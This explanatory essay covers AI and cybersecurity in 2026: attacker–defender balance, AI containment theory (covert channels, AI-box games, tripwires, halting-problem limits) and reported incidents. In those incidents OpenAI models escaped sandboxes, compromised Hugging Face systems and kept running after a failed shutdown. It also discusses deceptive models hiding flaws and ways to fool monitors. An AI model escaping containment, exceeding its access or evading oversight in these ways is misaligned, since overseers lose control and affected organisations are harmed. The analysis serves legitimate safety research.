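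The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited. The agents were faster and more thorough than people, cheap to run, and quick to learn from failure. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Most of the models that reached real systems during the summer's evaluations had also relied on basic weaknesses.

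This fits the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would make attacks cheaper and let more people carry them out. They also expected AI-enabled attacks to be especially well targeted and hard to trace, which the noisy searches of 2026 do not appear to be.

### A head start for defenders

Developers can delay attackers by giving defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products.

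In the earlier formula, this lengthens the supplier's lead. If Glasswing put a supplier 60 days ahead of attackers, a hospital that took 30 days to install the patch would not be exposed, unless attackers learned about the flaw from the patch.

The length of the head start depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports later tests in which the gap was about four months on some measures and seven on a simulated network attack. If those gaps applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, a comparable model that anyone could download would appear between March and June 2027. AISI has warned that earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will match recent jumps in ability.

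Open models are also cheap. One of AISI's network tests cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the same money. The low cost makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small to bother with.

Restrictions on strong models can also hinder defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that security teams responding to an attack lose time when a model refuses to help, while their opponents use models without such limits. Bianco works for the security research group at Cisco, which sells security products, but the problem is real. An analyst trying to understand a piece of malware may need to ask nearly the same questions as someone trying to write it.

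Early access also reaches organisations unequally. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations that lag behind in security. They benefit when Apple or Google makes its products safer, but many also run custom software that no large company will check. A hospital may have a modern operating system but still use an appointment program that one contractor wrote ten years ago.

### The best case for each side

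Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a strong argument in September 2026 that AI favours attackers, as Martin reported. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware sends a message back to the attacker. Automated systems are good at tasks with such a signal. Defensive work often lacks one, since a quiet network may be safe or may have an intruder on it.

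Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack usually wastes a little of the attacker's time, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thought that a person still had to weigh each important action and answer for it. He wrote that some company directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

This argument is strongest for people who run networks. The developers of a program do have clear signals, like the automatic patch tests in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and they can make mistakes in private before they release it. Chismon suggested that network operators start with low-risk uses too, and judge each action partly by how easily they could reverse it. The hospital might let an AI system disconnect an office laptop, but not the network that connects its drug pumps.

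The strongest argument that AI favours defenders is that they own the systems. They can remove old accounts, divide up a network, test software before release and prove parts of it correct, and attackers have to work with whatever remains. Most of the attacks of autumn 2026 succeeded against weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. If AI also makes those fixes easy, organisations could repair the known flaws they have long left unfixed, and attackers would lose the weaknesses they have depended on.

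That case depends on AI becoming good at the slow parts of defence, such as testing a patch on the hospital's own computers and finding forgotten machines. AI had not become good at these tasks by late 2026. Chismon regarded making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy as an unsolved problem, although the NCSC was building a system, Cyber Shield, that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and national infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats how to steer the balance towards defenders as an open question, because tools that detect flaws can help both sides.

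### What to measure

The most common measurements of AI and security are of what models can do. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. This growth could shift the balance towards either attackers or defenders, because a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a developer.

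AISI could measure the balance more directly by adding defenders to Zero Energy and varying both sides' budgets. Suppose an attacker needed $5,000 to succeed half the time against a defender who spent $1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio would be 0.2. If the defender then spent $2,000 and the attacker needed $20,000 to succeed as often, the ratio would fall to 0.1, meaning that greater investment favoured defence. If the attacker needed only $6,000, the ratio would rise to 0.33, meaning that greater investment favoured attack.

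For software already in use, attackers will keep their advantage as long as they take less time to exploit a flaw after a patch is released than organisations take to install the patch. It would also help to know what share of exploited flaws were zero-days, because a rising share would suggest that attackers were finding new flaws before defenders. Neither Sanabria nor the NCSC had seen this by the autumn.

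Researchers could also test for saturation by giving each new AI model the same old version of a program, with all earlier repairs included, and counting the serious flaws it finds. If the count keeps falling towards zero, the program is running out of flaws. If each stronger AI model finds as many as the last, defenders are still far from the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe's model starts to favour them.

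Someone needs to count successful breaches and their costs in a fixed sample of organisations, including those that never report breaches. The sample should separate large organisations from small ones, since an average could hide a fall in breaches at banks and a rise at hospitals. Attackers' costs are much harder to measure, and Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

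## Can a highly capable AI system be contained?

A container can limit the harm an AI system does, but nobody has shown that one can be both useful and reliable when the system inside is very capable. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of restricted environments twice in about three months. Computer scientists first described the underlying problem for ordinary programs, long before these models existed.

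### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. Operating systems could already prevent the program from reading files the customer had not offered it. Lampson wanted to prevent it from passing the data it did receive to the program's owner. If the program calculates the wrong tax, the customer at least has the wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

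Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A *storage* channel is one such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later. A *legitimate* channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill, where it could hide a few bits of information in the amount. A *covert* channel is not meant to carry information. For example, the program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed.

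Even a slow covert channel can do damage. At one bit per second, a program could send a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes, or about 10,800 characters of text in a day.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. The program could instead call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. Lampson proposed *masking* for the bill and the covert channels, where the customer decides what goes into them. The customer could work out the bill in advance from a price list, and the operating system could slow the program down or add fake disk activity until its behaviour matched the customer's specification.

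Lampson expected this to be expensive, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much each covert channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

Containing an AI is harder in one respect than the problem Lampson described, which was only to keep data in. An AI container is also meant to stop the program from acting on the world, for example by persuading the person who reads its output.

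### Conversations with a boxed AI

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tested this kind of persuasion in typed conversations of at least two hours. He played an AI system locked in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The gatekeeper could win simply by refusing, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. He won the first two games. In three later games, with thousands of dollars at stake, he won once and lost twice.

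*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that people other than Yudkowsky have since won his AI-box game in the role of the AI. The evidence is weak because there were few players and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would get out. Still, a human using only text persuaded some gatekeepers who had expected to refuse.

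Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), which the 2015 agenda cited. He proposed restricting what the system could say, for instance to a few yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers in a known order can still convey any one of about a million (2²⁰) prearranged messages, so he suggested shuffling the answers before anyone read them. He also thought people should never release an AI system from confinement.

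In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, about an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives one possible reason. An oracle that becomes superintelligent may acquire a goal of gathering knowledge, and could then choose its answers to get its users to run experiments for it.

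Some researchers saw containment as a promising temporary measure. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) considered confinement and Oracle AI among the best medium-term proposals. For the long term, they preferred systems that learn human values or have human-like designs.

### What the long survey wanted from a container

The contributors to the long survey listed four qualities that a container might need:

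- **Containment:** the AI system inside cannot have arbitrary effects on the world.
- **Robustness:** people cannot easily disable the container by accident.
- **Uptake:** AI developers want to use it, because it runs all their experiments without slowing them much and has familiar tools.
- **Inspectability:** researchers can examine the AI system in detail.

A container protects nobody if developers run their experiments outside it. The survey's contributors hoped that good inspection tools would attract developers to the container, since large programs spread over many computers are hard to debug.

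The software questions in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* start with where to build the barrier. It could be a virtual machine, part of an operating system, or a programming language that gives the AI system no way to use the network. The paper suggests offering prizes to a red team for finding flaws in existing products.

They also worried about the programs researchers would use to watch the AI system. A log file can contain special characters that control the window displaying it, so the system might hide part of its log from a reader. A flaw in a debugger, the tool programmers use to examine a running program, could let the system escape the container.

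On psychological containment, the survey proposes repeating Yudkowsky's experiment and recording which strategies work. It also recommends studying how governments prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A laboratory could screen its operators, log their keystrokes in a record they cannot alter, and stage false alarms to see how they make decisions under pressure.

Hardware containment deals with computers that have no network connection. These computers still give off radio waves and vibrations, and their power use varies. A program can influence all three, and so could use them to send signals. The survey calls for defences first against signals that existing technology could use, and then against any that the laws of physics allow. Engineers can test for the known signals, but it is hard to see how they could test for signals that depend on technology nobody has invented. They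 would also have to dispose of the computers safely after use.

Tripwires could stop an AI system if it used an unexpected amount of memory, opened a new communication channel or altered its own code too much. The survey also suggests a tripwire for a jump in general ability, which would require a good measure of general intelligence. It raises the questions of how to respond to an alarm by shutting down every part of a system spread over many machines, and what a laboratory or a government should do next.

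### Why insight may matter more than the walls

Suppose the container works perfectly and the AI system inside behaves well for a year. Its owners will eventually want to use the system and will have to decide whether to trust it. Its good behaviour would not prove that it is harmless, because a harmful system might also behave well while waiting to be released.

The length of a test matters much less than whether it could expose a deceptive system. If the owners initially think there is a 10% chance that the system is deceptive, and a deceptive system would certainly behave well, a year of good behaviour leaves their estimate at 10%. If a deceptive system would have a 50% chance of giving itself away during the year, the same good behaviour lowers their estimate to about 5%.

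The survey's contributors wrote that being able to inspect an AI system's beliefs and goals was important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se". They wanted to catch what they called the "treacherous turn", the moment when the system first has the idea of deceiving people.

Containment is still useful because inspecting a system takes time. If researchers discover a deceptive plan in a system that already has internet access, they may be too late to stop it.

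### Light, medium and heavy containment

James Babcock and János Kramár, who had both contributed to the survey, developed the idea with Yampolskiy in two papers. The Future of Life Institute and Elon Musk partly funded Yampolskiy's work on it. The 2016 paper includes a thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers.

Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, so a capable AI system might do the same and set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score field can hold. If the program that reports the score can handle larger numbers, the system could get an even higher score by breaking out of the game and into the server. Each barrier it broke would bring a higher score, so it would have a reason to escape even without any desire for freedom.

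Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that disconnecting a highly capable AI system from the internet would not be enough to contain it. The system could still falsify the test results, or change the computer's permanent software so that something survived into the next test. A good container should also keep the logs accurate, protect the tripwires, allow researchers to repeat a test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. No software available in 2016 did all of this.

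The 2015 research priorities point out a circular problem. Researchers test a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but testing a sufficiently capable system may itself be dangerous. They therefore need to choose a container before they know how strong it has to be.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, divided the options according to what they cost researchers.

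| Level | Cost to researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little more than using a new software library | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Special hardware, live supervision, preventing the system from remembering its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | A severe loss of usefulness | Shuffled yes-or-no answers, running the whole system in encrypted form |

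Light containment probably would not hold a superintelligent system, but competing teams would probably reject heavy containment because it would slow them down relative to their rivals. Medium containment is therefore probably the most that responsible researchers would accept.

One review found that all the major sandboxes and virtual machines it examined had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, so it recommended using several layers of different types. If an AI system has a 10% chance of breaking through each of three independent layers, its chance of breaking through all of them is 0.1%. For a more capable system with a 50% chance at each layer, the overall chance is 12.5%, and at 90% it is 73%. Layers therefore add little protection against a system that can usually break through each one. Alarms between the layers make them more useful, because the system then has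 to get through every layer without triggering an alarm.

Babcock and colleagues distinguished between *technical* tripwires, which monitor how a program runs, and *semantic* tripwires, which monitor what it is planning. In 2017 they could not design a semantic tripwire in detail because nobody knew how future systems would represent their plans. They wanted to keep an AI system from reading about its own tripwires. They also warned that developers might switch tripwires off after enough false alarms.

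Keeping information from the system can conflict with other safety work. A system that learns human values needs a lot of information about people, which it could also use to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues wanted containment for testing systems that would eventually be safe without it, not as a permanent solution.

### Every useful output is a channel

A contained AI system is useful only if its owners can get output from it, and once they act on that output, the system has influenced the world. How much harm this could do depends on what the output can contain.

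Suppose a hospital wants a contained AI system to plan its appointments. The staff draw up eight schedules, check that all are acceptable, and let the system choose one. Its answer carries three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. The worst it can do with that answer is pick the least convenient schedule.

The system may have a second channel if it also controls when the answer arrives. If someone outside can tell which minute of an hour the answer came in, the system can send any of 480 different messages (8 answers × 60 minutes). The hospital can close this channel by releasing the answer at a fixed time, an example of Lampson's masking.

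Now suppose the hospital asks the system to write new appointment software. The program may be thousands of lines long, and the hospital's computers will run whatever code it contains. The staff cannot approve every possible program in advance. They could have experts read the code, test it and run it with few privileges, but each of these safeguards might miss something.

The number of bits a contained AI system can output is only a rough guide to the danger. A single "yes" could do great harm if the question was whether to switch off an alarm, while a long poem might do none. The danger depends on whether people outside can tolerate the consequences of every answer the container lets through. Heavy containment makes this easier by blocking most answers, including many valuable ones.

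### The argument from computer theory

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. They narrowed the claim to "total containment" in the 2021 journal version.

The argument depends on the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always answer this correctly. For any proposed checker, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, for example, the program runs forever, so the checker is wrong.

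Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose Harm(R, D) always reports correctly whether a program R with input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
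4. The test's verdict on HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so the test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so a perfect test for harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search for whole numbers that disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. HaltHarm would then be harmless, because the search never ends. But mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and a perfect test for harm would have had to classify HaltHarm correctly even before they did.

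Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to containment by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program on any input. They called a system containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy would need the test they had proved impossible.

### What the proof leaves possible

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the program they are building, not every possible program. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The seL4 kernel could be proved correct for the same reason.

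One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A *busy beaver* is a very simple type of program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and researchers did not know whether about 40 other programs would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and produced a machine-checked proof that the record could not be beaten.

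The example also shows how hard particular cases can be. The record dated from 1989, so the proof took 35 years, even though it concerned programs far smaller than any AI system. The Centre's researchers acknowledged that AI systems might be very hard to predict in practice.

They also suggested that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. That would exclude a lot of useful work in 2026, when coding agents constantly write and run new programs. A more practical restriction is to limit how long each program may run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a system that always stops can pass its output to a judge, a program that replaces any unacceptable answer with a safe default. An agent that calls the same model in a loop needs a limit on the whole loop, which might otherwise run forever.

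Someone still has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. Engineers could not avoid the problem by checking a model's answer to every possible input, because there are too many inputs. A 40-character message can take 320 bits to store, which allows up to 2³²⁰ different messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The strongest practical reply is that a container does not need to predict what a program will do. If the hospital's drug pumps have no connection to the AI system, the hospital does not need to know what the system would have done to them. The hospital can also reject anything that is not one of the eight approved schedules. This rule will reject some excellent schedules as well as bad ones, so it is not the perfect filter that Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out, but the hospital may be happy with it. The long survey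 had already set this more modest aim of keeping behaviour within certain bounds without predicting it exactly.

Alfonseca and colleagues similarly conceded in 2021 that approximate methods might leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem does not rule out a container that fails once in a billion attempts, which would be an enormous achievement, but it offers no help in building one.

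Yampolskiy was still pessimistic about containment in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), but noted that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result only for arbitrary programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes part of that result, arguing that the theorem behind it does not apply to every trait a machine might have. The proof is therefore weak evidence about any particular container, and records of containers that failed are more informative.

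### Escapes and repairs in 2026

By 2026 developers routinely ran AI agents in sandboxes, which count as light containment on the 2017 scale. One practical reason was that a sandboxed agent needs to ask for permission less often. This is the sort of uptake hoped for in the long survey, although these sandboxes mainly guard against mistakes and prompt injection.

A more serious test of containment came in the summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Babcock and colleagues had described this circular problem,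 in which testing for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous.

In August OpenAI put a major training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes programs that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. These programs pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. This system comes close to the semantic tripwire that Babcock and colleagues could not specify in 2017. It looks for signs of trouble but does not give researchers the full view of a model's beliefs and goals that the survey's contributors wanted.

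On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The company had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face incident, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not enough. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

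Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed. The long survey had treated detecting a breakout and shutting the system down as separate problems, and in this case detection worked but shutdown did not.

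OpenAI then moved its frontier training offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes several layers of isolation and a red-team exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016 about flaws in virtual machines and communication between tests, so these kinds of weakness were already known.

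OpenAI is better off finding such flaws in an exercise than during training, and its models can search far more thoroughly than a small human team. But the exercise cannot show that no flaws remain. A deceptive model might also hide a flaw it had found, so a list of flaws is more informative than a report of none.

The company also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop, whereas in September the model continued when the shutdown failed.

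The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. If detection took 15 minutes again and the decision was immediate, a model would run for just under 16 minutes after the breach, compared with two and three-quarter hours in September. That is a big improvement, but the thieves who robbed Binance needed only four minutes to empty five wallets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that a job stops automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

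OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet make one as rigorous as those.

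Training without live internet access is probably medium containment, because it makes research less convenient but not impossible. Babcock and colleagues had expected responsible developers to accept about this much inconvenience. OpenAI accepted it only after light measures had failed twice. Other developers' models had also reached real systems that summer.

These measures apply to models in development. Customers want a finished agent to browse the web, send messages and install software, so the developer has to open many of the channels it closed during training. By then, the developer needs to have learned enough about the model to know which channels the model can safely use.

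## Is AI safety a branch of cybersecurity?

AI safety uses many of cybersecurity's methods but is not a branch of it. Many AI failures have no attacker, and developers can shape what an AI system tries to do, whereas security teams have no say in what attackers want. The comparison with cybersecurity is most useful for systems capable enough to look for ways around their restrictions.

People who defend comparing AI safety to cybersecurity make claims of different strengths. The most cautious is that AI safety can borrow methods from security. A stronger claim is that AI researchers also need security professionals' habit of assuming the worst case. The strongest is that the two fields face the same problem, with the AI system as the attacker.

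### Borrowing methods

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argued that AI safety was a young and underfunded field that could benefit from the methods of older ones. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke. Security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers to study how someone might deliberately build a harmful system. He also thought a safety mechanism does not really work unless it can resist malicious people.

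Several methods have carried over well from cybersecurity to AI safety. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to use red teams. The red team gets a trained model and tries to invent a believable situation in which the model would fail disastrously. Developers add each situation the team finds to the training material and repeat the process until the team finds no more.

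Formal verification is especially attractive here because a proof like seL4's remains valid however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions hold.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model inside an AI agent as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the software around it. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google and Nvidia, examines eleven real attacks on agents and discusses how this approach could have prevented them. CaMeL similarly limits what an agent can do after reading an attacker's text. Such rules may also help when nobody has attacked the agent.

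Other methods work poorly for AI safety. Software companies often give an almost finished program to volunteers and fix the problems they report. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought this would be a bad way to test a superintelligent system, because the test itself could be dangerous.

Borrowing from security also doesn't guarantee quick progress. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher presented adversarial machine learning to AI safety researchers as a cautionary tale. The field's failures include the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

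### The security mindset

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalled opening an ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for sending the company an address. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, treats this kind of inventiveness as the easier half of the security mindset. This half, called "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder half is finding the assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

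A programmer might protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. An attacker then has to steal both the file and the key. But the computer can still decrypt the passwords, so the attacker may be able to make it do that. Hiding more keys adds little protection, because a flaw that lets someone read one hidden file may let them read all of them.

A better solution is to store only a hash of each password. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so it never needs to keep the password. Someone who steals the file still can't log in by typing a hash from it. Even this assumes that the hash can't be used in place of the password, which is false on Windows networks that accept the stolen hash.

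Yudkowsky's main reason for applying this mindset to AI does not require a hostile person. Suppose a program accepts inputs of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average to produce the first failure, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program might find an input that makes it fail in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argued that the difference comes from searching for a particular outcome, whether a person or a machine does the searching. An AI system that searches for ways to achieve a goal could also reach states its designers never imagined, without any wish to harm them.

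Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that improves itself overnight. Someone had told him that it was unlikely to improve enough to be dangerous before morning. He replied that safety should not depend on that guess. The system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to approve it, and it should use only methods its operators have approved, rather than any they have not forbidden. More generally, he thought developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded.

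In the discussion of the essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that removing assumptions from a design would make it better, all else being equal. But he thought this would probably take much more work, and he was unsure whether developers could spare the time.

### The AI system as the attacker

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend. Christiano made the boldest claim about its relation to security in *Security and AI Alignment* (2016). According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he thought that every alignment problem is a security problem, and vice versa. His reasons were that an AI system in the real world has to keep working when people attack it, and that an attacker will probably cause any serious failure deliberately before it happens naturally.

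His second reason gives researchers something to study before dangerous systems exist. If a model might one day leak its owner's secrets to achieve its own aims, someone will probably try to make it leak them before then. But people's attempts may not always come first, since nobody had told OpenAI's models to target Hugging Face.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* explains why the system itself might become the opponent. Russell often points out that civil engineers have no separate field for bridges that stay up, because keeping a bridge up is part of building it. The essay replies that a badly built AI system could resemble a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for a good moment to collapse.

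The essay also compares AI systems to prisoners who do maintenance work. If guards start watching office block 17, the prisoners may do better work there and dig an escape tunnel in block 18. Similarly, a tool that lets researchers understand part of a model might make the model more useful without making it more secure.

Yudkowsky shares the worry, but his essay *AI safety mindset*, quoted in a reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, recommends never facing a superhuman adversary rather than trying to win such a contest. The essay says this rule has no strong analogue in traditional security. An AI developer decides whether to create the system and how to train it, while a website's owner cannot decide whether hackers exist.

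### Failures without an opponent

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's own evidence shows that many AI failures involve no attacker. They listed failures from 1959 to 2016 and deliberately left out hacking. In 1983 an early warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. In 2011 a user told a digital assistant "call me an ambulance", and it began calling the user Ambulance. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies the same kind of problem in agents that operate computers.

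A defender of Christiano's view could reply that an attacker might cause any of these failures on purpose. That is a good reason to fix them, but thinking about attackers would not necessarily have revealed them. The engineers of the warning system had to ask which natural events could look like a missile.

Engineers traditionally distinguish *safety*, protection from accidental harm, from *security*, protection from intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with two ways of checking a message.

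Suppose a doctor's computer sends a pump an instruction to give a patient 250 units of a drug. The computer adds up the digits and includes the total, 7, as a *checksum*. If interference on the line changes 250 to 260, the pump calculates 8 and rejects the message because the totals don't match. (Real checksums are more complicated and catch more errors.) An attacker can get around the check by changing the dose to 950 and the checksum to 14. To prevent this, the two machines can share a secret key and use it to calculate a *message authentication code*. An attacker who does not know the key cannot produce the right code for 950.

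Now suppose the doctor's computer runs an AI system that chooses the dose and has the key. Its training rewarded it for getting patients out of hospital quickly, so it picks a dangerously high dose. The checksum and the authentication code are both correct, so the pump accepts the dose. The pump would need a different protection, such as a maximum dose that the AI system cannot change.

Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives like this as a safety problem, because nobody intended the harm, and malicious insiders as a security problem. This is a sensible way to sort causes, but it can lead engineers to choose the wrong defences. If the AI system starts looking for a way around the maximum dose, the hospital needs the kind of defences it would use against a dishonest employee, even though the system's developers meant well.

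Other papers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Security-First AI* (2025) counts protection from both outside attacks and "internal corruptions" as security. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) argues that for agents the distinction "collapses". An attacker can turn a well-meaning agent into a weapon by poisoning its memory, and an agent with strong outer defences can still pursue harmful goals. These examples show that an agent needs both kinds of protection, but not that the two are the same, because an agent could have either one without the other.

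*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include an analysis of possible attackers. On this view, much of security is a branch of safety, which is nearly the reverse of the original claim. The view suits a hospital, which wants to prevent an overdose whether it comes from a hacker, a software error or a badly trained model. It fits cases such as the theft of a trade secret less well.

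### Secure but unsafe

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that AI developers already treat safety as security, and that this is a mistake. The leading companies publish frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then use. Singhal compares these frameworks with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under that standard, society's current values determine which risks are tolerable.

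A security policy is different because its owner writes it. It divides a system's possible states into permitted and forbidden ones, and a breach is any entry into a forbidden state. Singhal thinks the companies' frameworks mostly work this way, with the developer choosing the limits and then checking whether the model stays inside them. Singhal also cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, and never of a single component.

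A gun in a safe that only its owner can open is secure, but the owner can still shoot someone. Similarly, the hospital's agent could obey every restriction, so that a security test would find no breach, and still produce an appointment schedule that delays urgent patients. The staff might follow that schedule because they trust the agent.

Singhal acknowledges that security measures can reduce real risks, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous tools, and that engineers can design security for a whole system. The criticism is therefore strongest when a company cites a model's good behaviour under such restrictions as proof that the product is safe.

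### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, combine the resulting weight changes, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks. Similar changes are far more likely to break security software. For example, programs add random text, called a salt, to a password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. Adding the salt after hashing would make the salt nearly useless.

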